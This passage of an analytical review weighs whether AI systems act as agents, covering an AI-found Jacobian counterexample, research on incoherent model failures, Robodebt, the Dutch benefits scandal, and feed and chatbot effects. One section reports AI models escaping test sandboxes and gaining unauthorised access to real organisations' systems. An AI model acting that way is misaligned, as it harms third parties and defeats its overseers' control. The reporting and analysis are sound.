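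The mathematician John Baez, in a post of July 20, Baez (2026), gave the counterexample as:

F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But F sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, so the first output is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4 and the third is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2 = 0. Since three inputs give the same output, no formula can recover the input from the output.

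Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find the map, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. In his announcement, he credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. The model's contribution is harder to separate from Alpöge's here than in the unit distance case. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

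### Is mathematics a special case?

Defenders of the library view can reply that a proof can be checked without observing the physical world, so a model can practise mathematics on problems with known answers. That kind of checking can't show whether a new drug works. OpenAI itself calls mathematics a clear testbed because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs.

This is a good reason not to infer success in medicine from success in mathematics. But it also means dropping part of the original claim. Yiu and colleagues argued that nothing in a language model's training aims at the truth, but rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems does, within mathematics. The remaining claim is that models discover things only where they can test ideas without observing the world.

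Some researchers doubt models' ability to deal with novelty for a different reason. In a March 2026 interview, Melanie Mitchell, who has studied AI and human thought for four decades, said she did not think language models yet had the "world models" that people use to make sense of unfamiliar situations (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient. The unit distance proof, which appeared two months later, shows that a model can cope with one kind of novelty, but it is little evidence of whether a model could cope with an unfamiliar machine or kitchen.

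The blicket detector, a machine that children figure out by experimenting, comes closer to testing Mitchell's concern. Coding agents already run similar small causal experiments when they change one line of a program to see which test fails. We can't tell from older models' blicket scores how well a current agent would do with a machine it could operate.

### Goals and inconsistent failures

Models connected to tools have taken actions that nobody wanted. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Nine days before Anthropic published this, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

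A card catalogue can't do anything like this. But these were cybersecurity tests, so the models may have been carrying an assigned task too far rather than forming aims of their own. We also can't tell from three cases, found in a review of past tests, whether a model would keep pursuing the same aim in different circumstances, as the argument for catastrophe requires.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi deny that language models are optimisers. They point out that an optimiser adjusts a model's weights during training, but this doesn't make the trained model an optimiser. They add that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they continue to reason. The phrase comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong aim or by doing something different each time.

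To separate the two, they divided a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

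The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which might have explained the pattern, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

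Greater capability did not reliably make failures more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models were better at aiming for the right point and at moving towards it consistently, but their aim improved faster with size.

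Averaging several attempts reduces error. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, variance accounts for 75% of the error. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts variance to 0.03, or about 23% of the remaining error. But an agent can't average its actions this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This weakens one premise of the argument for catastrophe, but it supports Farrell and Shalizi less than their citation suggests, because people can have goals and still pursue them badly. The paper includes a survey in which one group of participants ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent, but few would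 conclude that intelligent people have no goals.

The tasks also leave out the case that worries Bengio most, in which developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks roughly matched what people wanted. When objectives don't match, the researchers worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would get better at doing what training rewarded. Their models date from 2025, and the result may not hold for agents that developers have since trained on longer tasks.

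### What the *Science* authors have said since

The four researchers who wrote the 2025 *Science* article no longer fully agree on how to describe agents. Farrell and Shalizi still treat them as language models that people have adapted for more complex tasks. James Evans, a sociologist, has moved closer to the agent view while keeping the comparison with institutions.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, March 2026) describes a future with billions of interacting minds, human and artificial. An agent facing a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. The paper reports that something similar happens inside a single reasoning model, whose working notes often read like an argument between people with different views. Encouraging this kind of exchange made the models more accurate, which suggests that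 it contributes to the reasoning but doesn't show that a model contains several minds.

Evans and colleagues compare the result to a corporation, which acts in ways that no member fully controls. They doubt that people can make billions of agents safe by correcting each one, and instead propose "institutional alignment", which would give AI agents roles with set rules. Their example is a courtroom, which works because the rules for judge, attorney and jury apply to whoever fills those roles.

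In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) write that AI systems are "not best modeled as humanlike minds" and call them a cultural and social technology. They also call a model "a new actor" that rewrites the culture it describes. They acknowledge a mild tension between using models to simulate people and denying that models are like people.

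AI can be both a social technology and an actor without contradiction. A bureaucracy is a social technology made up largely of clerks, who are agents. Comparing AI to a bureaucracy therefore leaves room for agents within it, and implies only that studying one clerk's mind would not explain what the whole bureaucracy does.

Other critics have also changed their arguments. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) accepts that agents can write code and keep rewriting it until it works. He calls them a "stochastic flock", after an earlier description of language models as parrots that repeat likely patterns. He objects that agents' errors build up unseen and that agents can't be accountable for them. He warns fellow critics against relying on the claim that AI doesn't work, because users can see that it often does.

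### Observations that would count against each view

Gopnik's test suggests an experiment that could count against the library view. Researchers would invent a series of machines whose rules appear in no text and let an agent choose what to try on each. They would need new machines every time, because models have already cited the blicket papers. If the agent worked out the rules as well as children do and used what it learned from one machine to explore the next, it would be doing more than passing on what people have written.

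Mathematics offers another way to test whether models only interpolate between texts they were trained on. When a model proves something new, experts can search earlier work for the main idea, and researchers with access to the training text can trace which documents contributed most to the proof. Interpolation becomes a less plausible explanation with each proof whose main idea has no clear source.

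The agent view would lose support if predictions based on a system's apparent goal failed whenever circumstances changed, as they did when researchers moved the coin in the video game. It would lose more if such predictions kept failing for capable agents trained on long tasks.

One experiment could provide evidence against either side. Researchers could deliberately reward an agent for the wrong outcome, then give it 100 attempts at a long task in environments that were not part of its training. If 90 attempts reached that same wrong outcome by different routes, working around obstacles, it would be hard to argue that the agent was only producing likely text. If the attempts instead failed in dozens of unrelated ways, and the failures varied even more on longer tasks, it would be hard to argue that such training produces the stable goals that the argument for catastrophe depends on.

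## Harm from simple rules, risk scores and recommendation feeds

Governments and companies gave authority to much simpler software long before anyone could test capable agents in this way. Australia's Robodebt scheme used little more than division to calculate the debts it claimed from people on benefits. The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which parents to investigate, and social media companies use ranking programs to decide what billions of people read. Inquiries and experiments on these systems leave little doubt that weak systems can contribute to serious harm, but it is harder to say how much of the harm would have happened without the software.

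### The Robodebt rule

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with what people on benefits had declared, and told them to explain any difference online. If a person didn't reply, couldn't prove the employer's figure wrong or agreed with it, the department divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then demanded repayment for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

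Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. The employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. In a simplified benefit system, the first $150 a fortnight is exempt and every dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents:

False debt per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425

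False debt for 13 fortnights = 13 × $425 = $5,525

This person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to $6,077.50.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. It can also miss a real debt. Someone on benefit all year who earned $300 in every second fortnight averages $150 a fortnight, which is exempt, although their benefit should have been $75 lower in each of the 13 fortnights they worked.

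Many different patterns of fortnightly pay add up to the same annual total, so a more capable program could not have worked out the fortnightly amounts from that total alone. It could have helped only by getting more evidence, such as payslips, or by not claiming a debt without it.

### What the Royal Commission found

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the product of Australia's highest form of public inquiry, explains in its overview (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, 2023) how the scheme departed from earlier practice. The department had compared the same records for years, but used a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. After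 September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The scheme also made people disprove the debt, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

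Officials had plenty of warning. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were. Government lawyers had also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the method of calculating overpayments would not change. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded from the pilot that 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

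Appeals did little to stop the scheme. A tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but it did not publish decisions at that level of review. The department corrected the individual cases and continued the scheme. It changed its approach only in November 2019, shortly before settling a case in the Federal Court.

The *Accountability and justice* report, which called for the royal commission, estimated that the government had claimed $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people. The government eventually refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

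The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the scheme had a net cost of about $565 million, according to a passage of the report that Minister Shorten read out. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records a further $475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

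### How much did the software add?

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". That makes it better evidence that serious harm requires little capability, but it also raises the suspicion that software had little to do with the harm. An economist quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* argued that Robodebt failed because people misjudged what the machine could do.

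For a while, officials applied the same bad rule without the online system, in a manual programme that began in July 2015 and, as the Attorney-General's Department notes, greatly increased the use of averaging. The online system worked so badly that it needed large numbers of temporary staff. But the savings that persuaded ministers depended on having almost no staff involved, so without the prospect of automation the government would have had less reason to attempt hundreds of thousands of reviews.

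It may be impossible to say what share of the harm the software caused, even with perfect information. Suppose officers can handle 20,000 cases a year and software can handle 400,000. Suppose also that checking proper evidence produces a wrong debt in 5% of cases, and averaging alone does so in 60%. The table gives the number of wrong debts a year.

| | Officers: 20,000 cases | Software: 400,000 cases |
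|---|---|---|
| **Proper evidence** | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| **Averaging alone** | 12,000 | 240,000 |

The worst case has 240,000 wrong debts. Removing the software prevents 228,000 of them, and removing the averaging rule prevents 220,000. These figures add up to far more than 240,000 because most of the errors needed both the software and the rule. So it can be right to attribute 95% of the harm to the software and also 92% to the rule.

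Restoring the old checks or obeying the tribunal would have stopped Robodebt, but a more accurate program working from the same annual figures would not have. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the welfare law scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

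Software had a narrower role in the Dutch childcare benefit system. Parents receive the benefit in advance, and the tax authority reclaims it if they did not qualify. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials then examined high-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not include a reason for the score.

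DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty found that lacking it raised the score. The model could also adjust its scores using the results of earlier cases.

Suppose 80,000 citizens and 20,000 non-citizens apply, and 5% of applications from each group contain mistakes. The office can examine 1,000 applications. If it picked them at random, it would examine about 1% of each group. If the citizenship input instead pushes 500 non-citizens into the top 1,000, the office examines 2.5% of non-citizens and about 0.6% of citizens. Non-citizens are then four times as likely to be investigated, even though both groups make mistakes at the same rate.

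The consequences then depended on the law and the people applying it. For years, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court treated entitlement as all or nothing. A family with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive €9,000 in benefit and have to pay the other €1,000. If the parents could prove they had paid only €900 of their share, they could have to return the whole €9,000. Officials also denied repayment plans to many parents they suspected of fraud. The court abandoned its strict reading of the law in October 2019.

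Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Without the model, the tax authority would still have had a law that could turn a small mistake into a ruinous debt. It also had other ways of finding people to apply the law to. In one of the best-known cases, an anti-fraud team stopped payments to several hundred parents because they all used the same childminding agency. If the law had been more lenient, officials using the model would still have investigated non-citizens unfairly, but a parent who was €100 short would have owed much less.

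The model had more influence over who came under suspicion than over how much they lost, which may be why accounts of its importance differ. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a Q&A on its report, calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) cites a parliamentary inquiry's finding that algorithms played a key part.

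Both scandals count as mass injustice. The Dutch government fell, but state institutions kept working, and courts, journalists and parliaments eventually exposed what had gone wrong. Neither case shows that a rule or a risk score could cause a catastrophe.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The gravest allegation against a recommendation feed is that Facebook's contributed to mass killing in Myanmar. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began an assault on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated the site as the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook accepted that year that it had not done enough to stop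 people using its service to incite violence.

The mission did not establish how much of the violence the posts caused, and asked for an independent investigation into this. In a 2022 report, Amnesty argued that Facebook's ranking algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya because such posts attracted attention.

Ranking was one of several things that could have gone differently. Members of the army ran pages that spread propaganda, and Facebook had few moderators who could read Burmese. A feed that just showed the newest posts would still have carried much of the hatred. The army had also driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. The feed therefore probably wasn't necessary for the persecution, though it could still have helped spread the hatred faster or given the army more public support.

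### Experiments on feeds

Researchers can study the effects of feeds by changing volunteers' feeds, although they can't test how a different feed would have affected events in Myanmar. Most of these experiments are about affective polarization, which means disliking people who support the other political party.

During the 2020 US election, a team working with Meta replaced the algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users with feeds that showed the newest posts first (Guess and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). Later researchers ran experiments without the companies' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X as people read them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and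 colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) paid people to use one of the two feeds that X offered.

| | Sample and duration | Change to the feed | Main political effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | More than 20,000 users on each platform; three months | Newest posts first | No detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes |
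| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users; one week, after three days without changes | Hostile political posts moved down, or more of them added | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer such posts, 2.5 degrees cooler with more, on a 100-degree scale |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users; six months | Five rankings that promoted constructive posts or reliable news | Gap between feelings for the two parties about 1.5 degrees smaller |
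| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users; seven weeks | X's algorithm switched on or off | Switching on moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right; switching off had no such effect; neither affected polarization |

Piccardi's team used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and distrust of opponents. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Moving these posts lower in the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group, and people reported less anger and sadness while reading. The effect on polarization was about as large as three years of the long-term rise in the United States, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for people who saw fewer hostile posts. The participants used X on a computer and already saw a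 fair amount of politics, so the result may not hold for people who use it on their phones and see little politics.

The changes in Stray's experiment lasted much longer, but the effect was small. The combined index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. The extension couldn't alter the feeds on participants' phones. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because people would then have a reason to write different posts.

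### Why switching a feed off may not undo its effects

Gauthier's experiment gives a reason to think that feed algorithms have more political effect than the 2020 result seems to suggest. About a quarter of the participants had been using X's chronological feed, which displayed only posts from accounts they followed. Half of this group switched to the algorithmic feed, and they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. The other three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, and switching it off did not change their opinions.

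The algorithm had shown people new accounts, many belonging to conservative activists, and people chose to follow them. The chronological feeds of participants who had switched the algorithm on would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Turning the algorithm off doesn't make anyone unfollow these accounts. An experiment that turns it off after years of use therefore measures its continuing effect and can miss lasting changes it has already caused.

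Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment react differently to political posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but could not rule out differences in personality. Their results come from one platform in the summer of 2023, and they note that such effects depend partly on the platform owner's preferences.

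None of these experiments can settle what happened in Myanmar. They took place in a rich country with many other sources of news, and they measured average changes in opinion, whereas mass violence may depend on very few people. If a feed led one user in 100,000 to take part in an attack, a country with 20 million users would have 200 such people, but an experiment with 9,386 participants would have only about a 9% chance of including even one. The experiments also changed the feeds of scattered volunteers, so they can't reproduce what happens when neighbours, local officials and soldiers all see the same rumour.

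There is fairly strong evidence that feeds change what people see and sometimes what they think. The evidence that ranking alone has caused serious harm is weaker than the evidence of harm from Robodebt, where investigators could trace a false debt to the calculation that produced it.

### Is a feed a narrow agent?

Feeds also complicate the argument that harm can come from systems that are not agents, because a feed has a good deal of agency by the standards of Chan and colleagues. How much it has depends partly on how far ahead its training looks. Suppose a reader clicks on 8% of cooking videos and 4% of angry political posts. After ten visits with only angry posts, however, the reader would start clicking on 12% of them. Over 30 visits with one item each:

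Cooking every time: 30 × 0.08 = 2.4 expected clicks

Anger every time: 10 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.12 = 2.8 expected clicks

A feed that maximises the chance of the next click will always show cooking posts. A feed trained to maximise clicks over the whole month could learn to show angry posts, because changing the reader's tastes brings more clicks later. The second feed uses the reader as a means to its goal, which is much closer to what people fear from AI agents. It still doesn't need to understand politics or people, only to have enough data to learn which sequence of posts gets more clicks.

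A feed that does no planning can also increase polarization. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes experiments in which people's choices continually updated the simple rankings they saw. Compared with a neutral ranking, one that combined personalization with a reward for engagement made the audience more polarized and led people to consume more extreme material.

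Real feeds also optimise imperfectly. The new rankings in Stray's experiment reduced the time people spent each day on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If X's feed had been maximising time on the site, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. X may have been aiming at something else, such as clicks or advertising revenue, or its feed may have been bad at achieving its goal. Either way, anyone who predicted the feed's behaviour by assuming that its goal was to keep people reading would have made mistakes.

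If feeds count as agents, the harm they do is still evidence that an AI system needs little general capability to be dangerous, but it no longer shows that a system can do harm without being an agent. The evidence for that would have to come from cases like Robodebt. Its averaging program would have done the same division whether it saved the government money or lost it. The people running the scheme, not the program, were pursuing a goal. They removed averaging from the description given to Cabinet and worked around tribunal decisions that threatened the savings.

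## Harm from chatbots that only answer

Robodebt's averaging program did harm because officials turned its results into debts. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such authority, and its text has no effect unless someone believes it, copies it or acts on it. Serious harm from such chatbots would be evidence that harm doesn't require agency, but not that weak systems can cause it, because the language models behind these chatbots are among the most capable AI systems in use.

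Most of the evidence concerns gradual changes in what large numbers of people write, study, read and believe. Researchers can often measure these changes quite precisely, but the social harm people infer from them, such as slower innovation or a manipulated election, is much harder to measure.

### Sameness in writing and ideas

The statistical account of language models predicts that they will make culture more uniform. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in an early experiment that ideas from a language model improved people's stories but made them more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six measurements and estimated that help from AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33).

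A larger experiment suggests that the loss depends on what people ask the model to do. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room. About half were native English speakers. One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before each task and could adopt, change or ignore them. A third group invented their own metaphors, then got suggestions from GPT-4o for explaining them.

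Software converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how close that list was to the average of the other metaphors on the same subject. A higher score means the group's metaphors were more alike.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain people's own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

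Without AI, the non-native speakers produced the more varied metaphors. When the model supplied ideas, both groups' metaphors became more alike, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically detectable. When people supplied the ideas, their metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people working alone, but the model made their explanations more alike in style.

Another 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing which writers had used AI. Metaphors by native speakers who had received ideas from the model scored about 5 points higher out of 100 for novelty and surprise. Writers therefore have a reason to accept a model's ideas even if doing so makes everyone's work more alike.

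Using a different model from everyone else may not help much. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They called this an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but there were also dozens of rarer comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original study had no human answers, so it can't show whether people would think of rivers just as often. They also found that changing the prompt could make the models' answers more varied.

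Published writing shows less sameness than the experiments suggest. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading human-computer interaction conference between 1982 and 2026. The papers became harder to read, but their vocabulary grew more varied. Papers could still sound alike if they all used the same varied vocabulary. Shared phrasing between papers, a more direct measure of sameness, began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had returned to its historical level by 2026.

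Other studies of academic writing have found small effects or none. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) reports that AI-assisted papers from outside the United States had moved 0.4% closer to American scientific writing by 2024, compared with similar papers written without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI handed in essays containing far more AI-generated text, but the length, readability and variety of vocabulary hardly changed.

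One reason for the difference may be that researchers usually have a finding before they ask a model to help describe it. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, that kind of help preserved the variety of ideas. Someone who asks a chatbot what to write about doesn't start with an idea, and studies of vocabulary would not detect the resulting loss of variety in ideas.

The number of users matters because a model makes two writers more alike when both take ideas from it. If 10% of writers take their ideas from one model, both writers in a randomly chosen pair will have done so 1% of the time, compared with 36% of the time if 60% of writers do. It is less clear that greater capability makes the problem worse. When Dong and Yakura had three models imitate their participants, every simulated group produced less varied metaphors than every human group. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, produced the least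 varied metaphors, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

None of these experiments measured whether less varied ideas lead to fewer inventions or worse books. If a group needs only one good idea, improving the average could be worth some loss of variety. In the metaphor experiment, however, the model's ideas improved novelty more for the weakest metaphors than for the best ones.

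### The range of scientific research

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article on cultural technologies, also worked on the largest study of whether AI narrows science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found 310,957.

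Another program placed each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, so that papers on similar subjects were close together. Hao and colleagues then drew samples of papers and measured how wide a region each sample covered. The typical region was 4.63% narrower for papers that used AI than for those that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which the researchers see as a sign that scientists were gathering around popular problems without building on each other's work.

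Most of this evidence predates chatbots, and Hao and colleagues call their results for the period since 2023 preliminary. The most common methods included support vector machines, which learn to sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few. These older methods have little general capability, so if they did narrow science, this would be evidence about systems that are weak and don't act.

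But papers that use AI could cover less ground without narrowing science. They made up only 0.75% of the papers in the study, and the rest could still cover the same ground as before. Scientists who already worked on problems with plenty of data may also have been the first to find AI useful. AI would narrow science only if it drew people away from other problems, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They found that AI papers were concentrated where data was abundant, and that a topic's earlier impact and funding explained little of this pattern.

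Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. The difference may be partly due to which scientists chose to use AI, although it remained when scientists with similar early careers were compared.

The most direct search for an effect of language models found little. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it compared pairs of papers to see how much their technical terms overlapped. In physics and mathematics, the average overlap barely changed. Computer science has become less varied since 2015 as researchers converged on subjects such as deep learning, but the decline in variety appears to have slowed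 slightly since 2021.

Papers in biology and medicine became more alike after 2022, as people who fear that science is narrowing would expect, but much of the extra similarity came from standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 terms used in these statements, the trend became much closer to those in physics and mathematics. A measure of average overlap could still miss the disappearance of a few unusual research topics, whose loss might matter more than a small change in the average.

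Language models may instead broaden what scientists read. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), scientists who began drafting papers with language models cited a wider range of work, including more books and less-cited documents. They also published between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. The same study found many papers with complex language and weak content. Before language models, complex writing tended to accompany better work, so reviewers now have more papers to judge and one less clue to their quality. This problem comes from many people using a good writing tool, and better tools could make it worse.

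### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Language models learned much of their information from sites where volunteers answer questions and write articles. If people ask a chatbot instead, fewer of them may visit or contribute to those sites, which would leave less new material for later models to learn from.

The clearest decline has been at Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions. An earlier estimate, based on a comparison with other websites, found that activity fell by 25% after ChatGPT appeared. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied which questions disappeared, using over two million questions posted between 2020 and 2025. An AI system graded a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, about 33% were basic and 15% were advanced. Three years later, under 7% were basic and 54%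 were advanced. Questions also shifted from common topics toward rare ones.

Losing the easy questions may do little damage, since many already have answers on the site. But the number of hard questions can fall even as their share rises. For example, if a site's weekly questions drop from 1,000 to 200 while the advanced share rises from 15% to 54%, the number of advanced questions falls from 150 to 108. People who later have the same problems can't find the answers those 42 missing questions would have received.

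A smaller site shows why it is hard to tell how much of such a decline is due to AI. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers a forum for people who write software for the Ethereum blockchain. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. But the most experienced users had begun to leave before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

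*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tests for this kind of existing trend. It compares 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. Repeating the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed often produced "effects" as large as those in published studies, because the communities had already been growing or shrinking at different rates.

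Posts to Reddit communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT appeared, but they had already been falling at that rate. This weakens studies that only compare a site before and after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may still have affected Stack Overflow, where a model can often supply working code.

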